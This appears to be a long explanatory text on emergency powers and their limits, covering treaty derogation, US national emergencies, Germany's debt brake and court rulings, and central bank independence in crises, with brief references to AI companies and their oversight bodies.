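The importers who sued had money, lawyers and full constitutional rights, whereas the usual targets of emergency sanctions are foreigners with few ties to the country and few legal arguments, according to a post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. As presidents use emergency powers more at home, they face stronger opponents in court. Judges have also begun to question presidents' factual claims. When Trump took control of Oregon's National Guard, a judge he had appointed found his reasons "simply untethered to the facts" and blocked the order. Diamond wants courts to examine dubious emergencies in this way more often.

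### Derogation under the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty in force since 1976 that binds both Germany and the United States, sets the conditions for derogation, which means departing from treaty obligations in an emergency. The emergency must threaten "the life of the nation", and the government must proclaim it officially. Each measure may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, and may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion, or violate the country's other international duties. The government must immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which articles it is departing from and why, and tell them again when it stops.

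A government may never suspend some rights at all. These are:

- the right to life
- the bans on torture, slavery and servitude
- the ban on imprisoning people because they cannot fulfil a contract
- the ban on punishing acts that were not crimes when committed
- the right to recognition as a person before the law
- freedom of thought, conscience and religion

The list leaves out fair trials and protection from arbitrary detention, which governments are much more likely to suspend than the rights on it. The UN committee that monitors the treaty has tried to fill this gap by arguing that governments must keep the courts open, since the protected rights would otherwise mean little.

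Under the Covenant, each government declares its own emergency, and the committee can criticise the declaration but cannot overrule it. In 2020 only a small minority of the treaty's parties sent notices, although most restricted movement and assembly. Some could rely on clauses that already permit limits for public health, so failing to send a notice was not always a breach.

Derogation has worked better where a domestic court could review it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain derogated from the Covenant and from the European Convention on Human Rights to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2004 its highest court largely accepted that there was an emergency, but held that detaining foreign suspects while leaving equally dangerous British suspects free was disproportionate and discriminatory. Parliament repealed the power the following year. The judges could compare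 the measure with its stated purpose without reassessing the intelligence about the threat.

| Arrangement | Who declares the emergency | Who can end it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weimar, Article 48 | President, with a minister's signature | President; Reichstag by majority, unless he dissolved it | None |
| Basic Law, state of defence | Two-thirds of the Bundestag, with the Bundesrat's consent | Majority of the Bundestag, with the Bundesrat's consent | None, but it must end when its conditions do |
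| National Emergencies Act | President | President; Congress, usually with two-thirds of both houses | One year, which the president can renew |
| Covenant, Article 4 | The government concerned | The government concerned | As long as the situation strictly requires |

### Three theories of emergency power

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that an emergency should become harder to extend the longer it lasts. The president could act alone for a week or two. After that the emergency would lapse unless a majority of the legislature approved it for two months. Extending it for another two months would take 60% of the votes, the two months after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. After about six months, 21 of 100 senators could end an emergency, whereas 34 can now keep one in force. Ackerman also wanted opposition members to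 chair the committees that oversee the emergency, so that those with a reason to look for abuse would see the evidence.

The rising majorities are meant to separate emergencies that nearly everyone recognises from those that mainly serve the party in power. Trump's border emergency would have failed the first vote. But an 80% requirement does little to limit emergency powers when the opposition is afraid to look weak. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France's National Assembly approved a state of emergency by 551 votes to 6, and its fourth vote, in July 2016 after an attack in Nice, was 489 to 26. The requirement could also let a determined minority end powers that the country still needed or demand something in return for its votes.

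South Africa's constitution has a mild version of the scheme. Parliament can extend a state of emergency once by a majority, and after that only with 60%. During the pandemic, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law, and a minister extended it month by month for two years without a vote in parliament. Officials facing a strict procedure may switch to a looser one, so a legislature that tightens one emergency power has to check the others.

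The ARTICLE ONE Act, a bill in Congress, would adopt the simplest part of Ackerman's idea by ending an emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to approve it. A Senate committee passed a version by 12 votes to 2 in 2019, according to POGO's *Bipartisan Coalition Urges Senate Leadership to Allow a Vote*, but it never became law. Representative Chip Roy has drafted a new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026). It would reverse the effect of *Chadha*, because the president would need a majority in Congress to continue an emergency instead of enough votes to block an override, but the president can veto the bill.

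Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, think such schemes are mistaken. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that governments always trade security against liberty and that an emergency changes the best balance. They think the executive has the information, speed and secrecy to find the new balance, while judges know less and are more likely to block a good measure than to catch a bad one. Judges should therefore defer until the danger passes. Posner and Vermeule reject the claim that emergency powers only grow, since American governments gave up most of their wartime controls after the Civil War and both world wars. *The Executive Unbound* (2010) adds that elections and public opinion restrain a president more than statutes do, and that a president who wants the public's trust has reason to accept outside scrutiny voluntarily.

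The D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic took roughly this attitude to Hegseth's claim of urgency. The argument is good where officials know something that judges cannot learn in time. But it assumes that the executive is honestly trying to find the best balance. The energy emergency did not depend on secret information, and anyone could see that its stated purpose conflicted with the government's actions. Voters also do little to protect a foreigner under sanctions or an unpopular minority, since neither has many votes.

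Oren Gross, a law professor at Minnesota, accepts that officials will sometimes have to break the law, but does not want the law to permit it. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003) he proposes that an official who believes an illegal act is necessary should commit it openly, explain why and submit to judgement. The public and its representatives could then ratify the act, compensate the victims, or remove and prosecute the official. Because the law never changes, the act does not become a precedent for later, smaller emergencies, and the risk of punishment gives officials a reason to be sure the act is necessary.

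Casey and colleagues describe how American presidents in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often acted without authority in a crisis, knowing that they risked impeachment and personal lawsuits, and how Congress decided afterwards whether to ratify the act or pay the damages. A judge fined General Andrew Jackson $1,000 for his conduct under martial law in New Orleans in 1815, and Congress refunded the money 29 years later.

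Gross's scheme depends on the threat of punishment, and presidents face little of it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that nobody can sue them for damages over their official acts, and in 2024 that they are at least presumptively immune from prosecution for such acts. Only impeachment and elections remain. The scheme also fails when an act stays secret, or when the official responsible is still popular because the danger has just passed. It suits unforeseeable cases that call for one brief act. A government that expects to need a power repeatedly would do better to define it beforehand.

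### What comparisons between countries show

About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions, so their effects can be compared. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt scored constitutions on how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much power it gains. They combined these scores with records of natural disasters and of governments' respect for rights.

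After controlling for the severity of the disaster, they found that more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more advantages. They had expected stronger emergency powers to save lives. Human rights also suffered more where declaring an emergency was easier. They favor the explanation that some governments use a disaster as a pretext to gain power and pay less attention to relief. Presidential democracies lost fewer lives than parliamentary ones, which slightly supports Posner and Vermeule's confidence in a strong executive.

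These are correlations, and they may reflect other differences between countries. A state with weak institutions, for example, may have both strong constitutional emergency powers and the bad roads, poor hospitals and unsafe buildings that make disasters deadlier. The scores also cover only constitutional texts. On that measure the American president has almost no emergency powers, because the 117 laws that grant them are ordinary statutes. The study is therefore decent evidence against assuming that a stronger executive handles disasters better, but weak evidence that changing a particular clause would save lives.

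### Do emergency powers accumulate?

The number of national emergencies in the United States has grown. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported an official count of 30 in force on 1 February 2019. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declared by 24 June 2026, of which 47 were less than a year old or had been renewed within the past year. The status of ten more is unclear. The oldest was declared in 1979 over the seizure of American hostages in Iran.

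Of the 34 emergencies on the list that have definitely ended, presidents revoked 32 and Congress ended one. The other expired in 2013, a year after President Obama declared a new emergency protecting the same Russian property. Yearly renewal has had a small effect, because four more emergencies seem to have lapsed when nobody renewed them, including the swine flu emergency of 2009. Another of the four was an emergency over the security of the electricity grid, which Trump declared in 2020. He declared a new one on the same subject in August 2026 (the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026)).

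A US president can renew a national emergency with almost no difficulty. In September 2026 Trump renewed the emergency that George W. Bush declared three days after the attacks of 2001, for the 25th year in a row, on the ground that "the terrorist threat continues" (Zhang (2026), in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). One of the emergencies over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because of a date error, and Trump then continued it as though it had not lapsed.

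The totals exaggerate the growth of power in some ways. Most of the emergencies are sanctions programmes aimed at particular foreign governments or groups, and Congress has often told presidents to impose such sanctions. The Iraq emergency is still renewed every year, mostly as paperwork, although its main provisions ended in 2014. The newer domestic emergencies matter more, and there are many of them. By Diamond's count, Trump issued about as many emergency orders outside IEEPA in one year as any earlier president this century did in one or two full terms. The count is rough because it includes any order that contains the word "emergency".

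Elsewhere, emergencies have ended when someone other than the executive had to vote for them. Germany's epidemic declaration lasted 20 months, and France's state of emergency lasted two years and six parliamentary votes. France ended it by passing an anti-terrorism law that permanently gave the police milder versions of some of the emergency powers. Counting it simply as an emergency that ended would therefore overstate the success.

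Emergency powers also last when ordinary government comes to depend on them. In 2001 Congress let the main export-control law expire, and Bush declared an emergency to keep its regulations in force. American export controls depended on that emergency until 2018, when Congress passed the permanent law that now authorizes the controls on AI chips. Trump renewed the emergency again in August 2025.

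## Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing

Germany's Basic Law limits government borrowing through a rule known as the debt brake. Parliament suspended the limit in March 2020 and declared an emergency for every year from 2020 to 2023 so that it could borrow more. In November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down an attempt to extend the suspension's effect, and in March 2025 two-thirds of parliament voted to loosen the limit itself.

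### The rule of 2009

Under the old rules, the federal government could borrow as much as it invested, and more if the economy was out of balance. Judges checked only whether the government's account of the economy was plausible, and critics complained that the exception had become the norm. In 2009, during the financial crisis, two-thirds of both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat voted for a stricter rule. It applied in full to the federal budget from 2016.

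The rule limits the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35% of GDP. The structural deficit is the part that remains after removing the effects of the economic cycle. In 2024 Germany's GDP was about €4.3 trillion, so the limit was about €15 billion. If a recession cost the budget an estimated €10 billion in lost taxes and extra benefits, the government could borrow €25 billion. In a boom it would have to borrow less than €15 billion. When actual borrowing differs from the limit, officials record the difference in a control account, and the government has to work off any excess above 1.5% of GDP.

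The escape clause in Article 115 of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* lets parliament exceed the limit in a natural disaster or an "unusual emergency" beyond the government's control that substantially harms the state's finances. A majority of all Bundestag members, including those absent, must approve, and parliament must adopt a plan to repay the money within an appropriate period. A governing coalition normally has that majority, so it can suspend the debt brake without the opposition, although amending the debt brake takes two-thirds of both chambers. The drafters wanted a limit that lenders would believe and that would still let a government respond to a disaster.

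### The unused pandemic money

The government had planned to borrow nothing in 2020. On 25 March the Bundestag declared an emergency under the clause for the first time, and by July it had authorised about €218 billion of borrowing for the year. For 2021 it authorised €180 billion and then another €60 billion, which the government turned out not to need.

In December 2021 a coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and the pro-market Free Democrats took office. The Greens wanted large investments in climate protection, while the Free Democrats refused to raise taxes and wanted the debt brake back in 2023. The coalition satisfied both by moving the unused €60 billion of borrowing authority to a climate fund outside the ordinary budget. According to the industry federation BDI, the fund supports electric vehicles, railways and building work.

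The coalition counted the whole €60 billion as debt for 2021, when the limit was suspended, although the fund would borrow most of it later. If the fund borrowed €20 billion in 2024, Germany's debt would rise by €20 billion that year, but none of it would count against the 2024 limit. The Bundestag approved the transfer in January 2022, changing the 2021 budget after the year had ended.

### The judgment of November 2023

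A group of 197 Christian Democratic members of the Bundestag challenged the transfer. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 November 2023* (2023) declared it void for three reasons, each sufficient by itself.

They did not dispute that there was an emergency. The court can fully review whether an event was an unusual emergency beyond the government's control, and it had no doubt that Covid was one. An ordinary downturn would not qualify, nor would a crisis that the government had caused or could have foreseen long in advance.

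The transfer failed partly because the judges required a causal link between the borrowing and the emergency. Article 115 does not state this requirement explicitly, but they inferred it from the clause's role as an exception. Without it, a government could use a suspension as "a favourable opportunity" to borrow for its general policies. The judges left parliament wide discretion over how much to borrow and what to spend the money on, and did not ask whether parliament could have raised taxes instead.

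The longer a crisis lasts and the more parliament has already borrowed, the less discretion it has and the more detailed its reasons must be. By January 2022 the pandemic was almost two years old. The government argued that climate investment would revive an economy weakened by Covid, but it did not explain why the €60 billion had gone unused or what earlier payments to the fund, which dated from 2010, had achieved.

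The court also held that parliament must declare the emergency separately for each year, and that the government must borrow the money in the year for which parliament authorised it, after which any unused authority expires. These rules apply to separate funds too, because otherwise a government could borrow far more than it needed in an emergency year and "save up" the rest. The government argued that investors needed certainty over several years. The judges answered that parliament could declare the emergency again each year if the crisis continued.

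The remaining reason was timing, since parliament must pass a supplementary budget before the year in question ends.

The German court kept the required majority the same and demanded better reasons, whereas Ackerman proposes rising majorities. A stubborn minority therefore cannot block borrowing that is still justified, but the method works only if judges can recognise a bad reason, which is easier with budget figures than with secret intelligence.

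### The budget crisis and the end of the coalition

The climate fund lost €60 billion on the day of the ruling. ING's *Germany suddenly has a €60bn hole in its budget* (2023), published that afternoon, predicted that the coalition would miss its deadline for the 2024 budget. Parliament did not pass it until February. The government froze new spending commitments, and a briefing on the legal site Conventus Law warned that this could affect subsidies for chipmakers, hydrogen producers and many others. In December the government ended its subsidy for electric cars with about a day's notice. Farmers drove tractors into Berlin to protest against a plan to end their tax relief on diesel.

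The government had used similar accounting for a fund that paid part of people's energy bills after Russia invaded Ukraine. It therefore asked the Bundestag to declare an emergency for 2023 as well, and the Bundestag agreed about two weeks before the end of the year. The escape clause still worked for spending clearly linked to a shock, even though the government had already spent most of the money. *Exceptional emergency situation also in 2023*, from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, argued for returning to the debt brake afterwards because moderate debt leaves room to borrow in the next crisis.

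The coalition kept to the limit in 2024 but could not agree on how to do so in 2025. The chancellor, Olaf Scholz, wanted to declare another emergency, this time over the war in Ukraine. The finance minister, Christian Lindner of the Free Democrats, refused, and Scholz dismissed him on 6 November 2024. The government lost its majority, and Germany held an early election on 23 February 2025. The ruling contributed to the collapse by removing the €60 billion that had allowed the parties to avoid choosing between higher taxes, more debt and less climate spending. Their disagreements about economic policy in general and the stagnating economy also contributed.

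### The amendment of March 2025

Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democrat who won the election, had promised to keep the debt brake. Five days after the vote, President Trump quarrelled with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, on camera at the White House, and on 3 March Trump paused military aid to Ukraine. The next day Merz and the Social Democrats announced plans to amend the Basic Law.

A constitutional amendment exempts defence spending above 1% of GDP from the debt brake. Defence spending here includes civil defence, intelligence services, the protection of IT systems, and aid to states attacked in breach of international law. If Germany spends 3% of GDP on these items, it can borrow two-thirds of the money outside the limit. The amendment also created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate protection, to be spent over 12 years, and allowed the states to run a combined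 structural deficit of 0.35% of GDP.

The parties hurried partly because of the election result. The Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens had won 413 of the 630 seats in the new Bundestag, seven short of two-thirds. They would have needed votes from the Left party, which opposed more military spending, or from the far-right AfD. The three parties had more than enough seats in the outgoing Bundestag. Members of the AfD and the Left asked the Constitutional Court to stop its session, but the judges refused because an outgoing parliament keeps its full powers until its successor convenes.

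The Bundestag passed the amendment on 18 March with 512 votes in favour, 23 more than it needed, and 206 against. The Bundesrat approved it three days later, and the new Bundestag met on 25 March. The Greens had used their deciding votes to win €100 billion for the climate fund, the exemption for aid to states under attack, and a condition that the new infrastructure money must come on top of ordinary investment.

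That condition is weak. The Basic Law requires only an "appropriate" share of investment in the ordinary budget. The Bundestag set the share at more than 10% in a separate resolution, according to the law firm Noerr's summary, *Bundestag approves exemption from the debt brake for defence spending*. If the government already planned to invest 12% of a €500 billion budget, it could move nearly €10 billion of that investment to the new fund, still pass the test, and spend the freed money on pensions.

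The defence exemption also allowed more borrowing for other purposes. In 2024 the ordinary defence budget was about €52 billion, while 1% of GDP was about €43 billion. Under the exemption, about €9 billion of existing defence spending would not have counted against the limit, so the government could have borrowed that much more without increasing defence spending.

### How the government has used the new room

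The budget for 2027, which the Bundestag adopted on 27 November 2026, shows how much of Germany's borrowing now falls outside the debt brake. The Czech news site První zprávy's *Německo schválilo rozpočet. Půjčí si přes 210 miliard eur* (2026) gives these figures:

| Planned federal borrowing in 2027 | € billion | Counts against the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary budget | 38.4 | Yes |
| Defence and security above 1% of GDP | 84.6 | No, since 2025 |
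| Infrastructure and climate fund | 57.8 | No, since 2025 |
| Armed forces fund | 29.7 | No, since 2022 |
| Total | 210.5 | |

The armed forces fund comes from an earlier amendment, which parliament passed in June 2022, about three months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The €38.4 billion is the most the debt brake permits for the year. It exceeds 0.35% of GDP mainly because the calculation allows for a weak economy and leaves out some financial transactions, such as loans. Total borrowing is more than five times as large. Since the Second World War, Germany has borrowed more in nominal terms only in 2021, during the pandemic.

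Spending in the core budget will rise by €31.4 billion. *Germany* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, puts the defence increase at €27.1 billion and the debt service increase at €11.2 billion, so the rest of the core budget has to shrink by about €7 billion. The limit therefore still constrains ordinary spending, although the government can ease some of the pressure by moving investment to the infrastructure fund. Interest on the exempt debt is not exempt, so heavy defence borrowing will leave less room for other spending each year.

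The governing parties had also promised to reform the debt brake permanently. In July 2026 ntv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026) reported that the commission they had appointed could not agree and would submit three rival proposals. The parties were divided too, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Schwarz-Rot* (2026).

### Did the debt brake work?

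The rule's defenders can say that it did what an entrenched rule should do. A coalition that tried to get around it with accounting lost in court. A later government that wanted much more money had to publish a text, defend it in parliament and win over a party outside the government. Every member's vote is on record, so voters know whom to blame. By contrast, extending the American suspension of the Affiliates Rule took one official's signature. Germany also had a serious reason for the change, because it had relied on American protection for 75 years and now had grounds to doubt it. Once the shock had passed, the parties could not agree on a further reform, which suggests that the two-thirds requirement still has some force.

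Debt fell while the rule applied. *German balanced budget amendment*, an encyclopedia article, credits the rule with helping to bring debt down to 59.5% of GDP before the pandemic. Low interest rates and steady growth probably caused much of the decline.

Critics can answer that the two-thirds requirement delayed the change by only two weeks. The parties announced their plan on 4 March and passed it on 18 March in the outgoing parliament, after voters had elected a new one. Under the escape clause, parliament would have had to declare an emergency every year, show how the borrowing would help and adopt a repayment plan. The new defence exemption, a response to a shock that lasted weeks, requires none of these and has no upper limit or end date. The two-thirds requirement now protects the exemption as well as the borrowing limit, so repealing the exemption would take another such vote even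 if the threat to Europe receded.

The infrastructure fund is the critics' best evidence. Germany's bridges and railways had decayed over decades, for reasons unconnected with Trump's treatment of Ukraine. The fund closely resembled the borrowing that the court rejected in 2023, when a government had used an emergency as an opportunity to pay for other plans. The new borrowing was lawful in 2025 because parliament had amended the constitution, and judges can review an amendment only against the Basic Law's unamendable core.

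The critics are right about the fund but less so about defence. Rearming takes many years, so it fits badly under a clause meant for sudden emergencies, which parliament must declare again every year. An amendment was the honest way to do it, though it could have included a cap or a review date. The Social Democrats wanted the fund as one condition of their agreement, and the Greens then asked for a share. A two-thirds rule stops changes that only the government wants, but it also lets other parties demand concessions for their votes. When most parties want to borrow, nobody in the negotiation has a strong reason to refuse on behalf of future taxpayers.

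### What the court added

The court recognized this problem and wrote that a parliament which limits its own borrowing gives up some freedom now so that later parliaments keep theirs. Christian Waldhoff, a law professor in Berlin, takes up the same idea in the title of *The Debt Brake as a Means of Intertemporally Safeguarding Freedom*. A parliament can limit itself in this way, but it is tempted to interpret its own exceptions generously when it wants to borrow more.

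In Germany, a quarter of the Bundestag's members can ask the court to review a law without showing that it has harmed them. The Christian Democrats had a political motive to find the flaw in the transfer and enough seats to sue. The judges decided what the escape clause meant on points its text didn't cover, whereas OpenAI interpreted its own framework in the case of Astra. The remedy didn't need the government's cooperation, because voiding the law removed the authority to borrow. Ministers could not pay a fine and keep the money.

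The court's ruling, however, came almost 22 months after the Bundestag's vote, when companies had already planned around the subsidies. In November 2022 the court had refused to restrict the fund while the case was pending, because it thought that doing so would cause more harm than waiting. In an emergency that causes its damage within days, a review this slow could only settle what is allowed in the next one.

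The same kind of challenge would now be harder to bring. Members of the Bundestag need a quarter of its seats, currently 158, to file a case. The Greens and the Left have 149 between them and refuse to work with the AfD, which has about 150. A state government could also ask the court to examine how the federal government uses the infrastructure fund, but the states are due to receive €100 billion from it.

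## Central bank independence in wars and financial crises

German politicians decide how much the country borrows, and judges check the decision afterwards, but most rich countries leave interest rates to a central bank whose leaders serve fixed terms. They do this because a government facing a war, a slump or an election tends to want lower rates than are good for the country later. Governments rarely give up the power to overrule the bank, however, and economists have worked out how that power affects the bank's behaviour.

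### Why promises of low inflation fail

The standard model goes back to Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott in 1977 and to Robert Barro and David Gordon in 1983. Workers and firms agree on wages before they know what inflation will be. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people and output rises:

y = π − πᵉ + ε

Here y is output, as a percentage above or below its normal level, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The last term, ε, is a shock such as a banking panic, and it averages zero. The policymaker dislikes inflation and would like output to be k percent above normal, perhaps because taxes and monopolies keep the normal level too low. Its loss is

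L = ½[π² + λ(y − k)²]

where λ is the weight it gives to output.

When the policymaker acts, people have already formed their expectations. Substituting the first equation into the second and setting the derivative with respect to π to zero gives its best choice:

π = λ(πᵉ + k − ε) / (1 + λ)

But the public can do this calculation too. The shock is zero on average, so people expect πᵉ = λ(πᵉ + k) / (1 + λ), which solves to πᵉ = λk, and average inflation is also λk. Output is ε / (1 + λ), which averages zero. If λ is 1 and k is 2, inflation averages 2% a year and average output is no higher. The policymaker would do better to promise zero average inflation, but if people believed the promise, it would gain by breaking it.

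In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed that the government appoint a central banker who cares less about output than the public does, and not interfere with that person's decisions. A banker who gives output a weight (λ) of ¼ instead of 1 brings average inflation down from 2% to 0.5%. But this banker also does less in a recession. After a shock of −2, output falls by 1% under a policymaker who shares the public's preferences and by 1.6% under the conservative banker. Rogoff showed that the best choice is somebody more conservative than the public who still gives output some weight.

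### A bank that the government can overrule

Rogoff's banker cares too little about output, which does the most harm in a severe crisis. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) therefore lets the government overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty that it set in advance. The penalty might be a public fight, a vote in parliament or a loss of trust among lenders.

Suppose the cost of overriding the bank is 1, in the same units as the loss. If the government's λ is 1, it gains more than that by overriding whenever the bank's inflation rate is more than one percentage point from the rate the government would choose. The bank knows when it would be overridden. In the table, the bank's λ is ¼, and people expect inflation of 0.6%, slightly more than the 0.5% this banker would produce if the government could not override.

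| Shock to output | Inflation the bank prefers | Inflation the government prefers | Inflation the bank sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| −2 | 0.9% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| −10 | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

When shocks are small, the bank sets policy as it prefers. After a medium shock, it concedes just enough to avoid an override. After a very large one, it does almost everything the government wants, holding back only one point, a gap too small for the government to find an override worthwhile. If the shock worsens further, the bank responds as fully as the government would.

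In this model, the government never overrules the bank. The fact that an oversight body has never been overruled is therefore poor evidence that it is independent, because it may have given way whenever it expected to lose. Its conduct in calm years is also a poor guide to how it would act in a crisis. The same is true of a company trust that executives have never defied.

A central bank that gives way to the government has not always failed. In Lohmann's model, the government wants the bank to give way in a disaster, so it sets a penalty for overriding the bank that is neither zero nor prohibitive. But the model assumes that both sides see the same shock and that the penalty is the same in an emergency as at other times. A government that can exaggerate the danger, or whose popularity jumps at the start of a war, will get more concessions from the bank than the designer intended. The model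 also assumes that, apart from its wish for extra output, the government wants what the public wants, whereas an AI company that overrules its own safety committee may just want the revenue.

### The Bank Charter Act

Britain's Bank Charter Act of 1844 aimed to stop the Bank of England, then a private company, from causing inflation by issuing too many banknotes. The Bank could issue £14 million of notes against government debt and other securities, but had to back every further note with gold or silver. The act had no escape clause, although Robert Peel, the prime minister who introduced it, wrote privately that if a crisis required someone to take responsibility for acting, men would be found to do it.

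In October 1847, three years after Parliament limited the Bank of England's note issue, banks were failing and the Bank's reserve of notes was nearly gone. The prime minister and the chancellor wrote to the Bank recommending that it lend more, on condition that it charge at least 8% interest. If it broke the law by doing so, they would ask Parliament for an act of indemnity, which would protect it from the legal consequences. The news alone calmed the panic, and the Bank never had to exceed the limit. In November 1857 ministers sent a similar letter with a minimum rate of 10%. This time the Bank exceeded the limit by about £2 million on its books, of which less than £1 million reached the public, and Parliament passed the indemnity the next month.

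The third letter followed the failure of Overend, Gurney and Company, a large London finance house, in May 1866. The Bank had looked at the firm's books and refused to rescue it, but lent heavily to everyone else with good security. It charged 10% for about three months and stayed within the limit. After each of the three crises, the act applied again, unchanged.

This is the clearest record of suspension and return among the cases here, and the conditions explain much of it. At 8% or 10%, only people who badly needed money borrowed, and they repaid as soon as they could find it elsewhere. Ministers had to defend the letter in Parliament, so sending it was a political risk. The Bank also had to want the money. Panics are also short, which helped. Oren Gross's proposal that officials break the law openly and then be judged for it looks much better here than it does for American presidents.

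The letters had a drawback, because by 1866 every banker in London could expect one. In 1873 the chancellor, Robert Lowe, introduced a bill to write the practice into law, with a minimum interest rate of 12%, but withdrew it. The method did not survive the First World War. In August 1914 ministers sent another letter, and within days Parliament let the Treasury issue its own notes without gold behind them. Britain returned to gold only in 1925. A 1928 act finally added an escape clause, under which the Treasury could let the Bank exceed a new limit for six months at a time, and for no more than two years without Parliament's approval.

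### The Federal Reserve's wartime peg

In April 1942, four months after the United States entered the Second World War, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to hold down the government's borrowing costs. It bought short-term Treasury bills at a fixed yield of 0.375% and kept long-term bond yields at or below 2.5% by buying any bonds that other investors would not. A central bank that does this gives up control of the money supply, because it has to create money whenever investors want to sell. Few people objected during the war, when price controls and rationing held inflation down.

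The peg on long-term bonds continued after the war ended in 1945. Consumer prices rose by almost a third between mid-1946, when most price controls were lifted, and the summer of 1948. The Treasury agreed to let the Fed free the bill rate in 1947 but insisted on keeping the ceiling on bond yields. It owed about $250 billion, so each extra percentage point of interest would eventually cost $2.5 billion a year, in a budget of roughly $40 billion. It also did not want the bonds that millions of people had bought out of patriotism to lose value.

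The Korean War intensified the dispute. By February 1951 prices were about 9% higher than a year earlier. President Truman called the Fed's whole rate-setting committee to the White House on 31 January, and his staff then told reporters that it had promised to support the bond price. Marriner Eccles, a governor whom Truman had refused to reappoint as chairman, gave the press the Fed's own record of the meeting, which contained no such promise. On 4 March the Treasury and the Fed announced an "accord" that freed the Fed from the peg, five and a half years after the end of World War II, which had been the reason for it.

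No law had required the Fed to hold down yields, and no president had formally overruled it. It gave in to the government, as the central bank in Lohmann's model does, but it kept the policy after the shock had passed, which the model does not account for. The war had left a debt that made higher interest rates more expensive for the Treasury than they had been in 1942, so the emergency itself created a reason to keep the emergency policy. The British letters created no such reason, since the government made no money from letting the Bank lend at 10%. The peg also had no end date, and the Fed had to win a public dispute to end it.

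### Emergency lending under section 13(3)

The Fed normally lends only to banks. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in 1932, lets the Fed lend to almost anyone in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if at least five of its governors agree. The Fed made 123 small loans under it in the 1930s and then made no more for seven decades.

In March 2008 the Fed used the power to help JPMorgan buy Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank, and in September it lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG. In between, it let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, saying that Lehman lacked the collateral for a loan. The governors declared the emergency, chose the borrowers and set the terms themselves. Many economists think the AIG loan prevented something much worse, but it put public money at risk for one company, which is a decision legislatures usually make.

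The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 kept the power and narrowed it:

- The Fed may lend only through programmes open to a broad class of borrowers, and not to save a single company.
- The Treasury secretary must approve each programme beforehand.
- Insolvent firms may not borrow, and the collateral must be good enough to protect taxpayers.
- The Fed must tell Congress within seven days who borrowed and on what terms, and update it every 30 days.

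The Fed's own 2015 rule defined a broad programme as one with at least five eligible borrowers. It also required an interest rate above the normal market rate and ended each programme after a year unless five governors and the Treasury renewed it. The approach is close to the Bank of England's in 1866, when it lent to the market and let Overend, Gurney fail.

The narrower power worked quickly enough in March 2020, when the Fed opened a series of programmes within weeks of the first lockdowns. In November, after Trump had lost the election, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin used the Treasury's veto to stop several of them from being extended beyond the end of the year, although the Fed said publicly that it would prefer to keep them all. His supporters thought markets had recovered and the emergency was over. His critics thought he wanted to leave the next administration with fewer tools.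 Whatever his motive, the need for Treasury approval kept those programmes from continuing by default.

Ben Bernanke, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson, who ran the American response in 2008, object in *Firefighting* (2019) that Congress took away tools the next crisis may require. A ban on rescuing a single company looks risky if that company's failure would bring down the rest. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, officials used a different emergency power, over deposit insurance, to protect its large depositors, and created a new 13(3) programme for all banks. The deposit insurance power also required several agencies to agree.

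### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

Fed governors serve 14-year terms unless the president removes them "for cause". On 25 August 2025, President Trump told Lisa Cook, a governor appointed by President Biden, that he was firing her. He cited an allegation that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had described two properties as her primary residence on mortgage applications, which can bring a cheaper loan. Cook denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged her. No president had ever fired a Fed governor. Trump had spent months demanding much lower interest rates, and replacing Cook would give his appointees a majority on the seven-member board (Sherman 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*).

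Cook sued, and the lower courts kept her in office. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court also kept her in office, by five votes to four. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains why the majority rejected the government's argument that the president alone decides what counts as cause. The majority held that courts can review the decision and keep a governor in office while they do, and that the president must give a governor notice and a chance to answer before dismissal. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the protection against removal without cause would otherwise be "little more than at-will employment".

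Those holdings matter because of timing. If Cook had lost her seat in August 2025 and won back pay three years later, the president would have had his majority in the meantime. In Anthropic's case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit accepted that a chance to respond after the Pentagon had acted was enough.

The Court did not define "cause". It thought the government's definition too lenient and Cook's too strict, and asked for a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. Semafor's *supreme court punts on future fed firings* concluded that this left room for further attempts to fire governors. A footnote in the opinion noted that nothing stopped Trump from trying again with proper notice.

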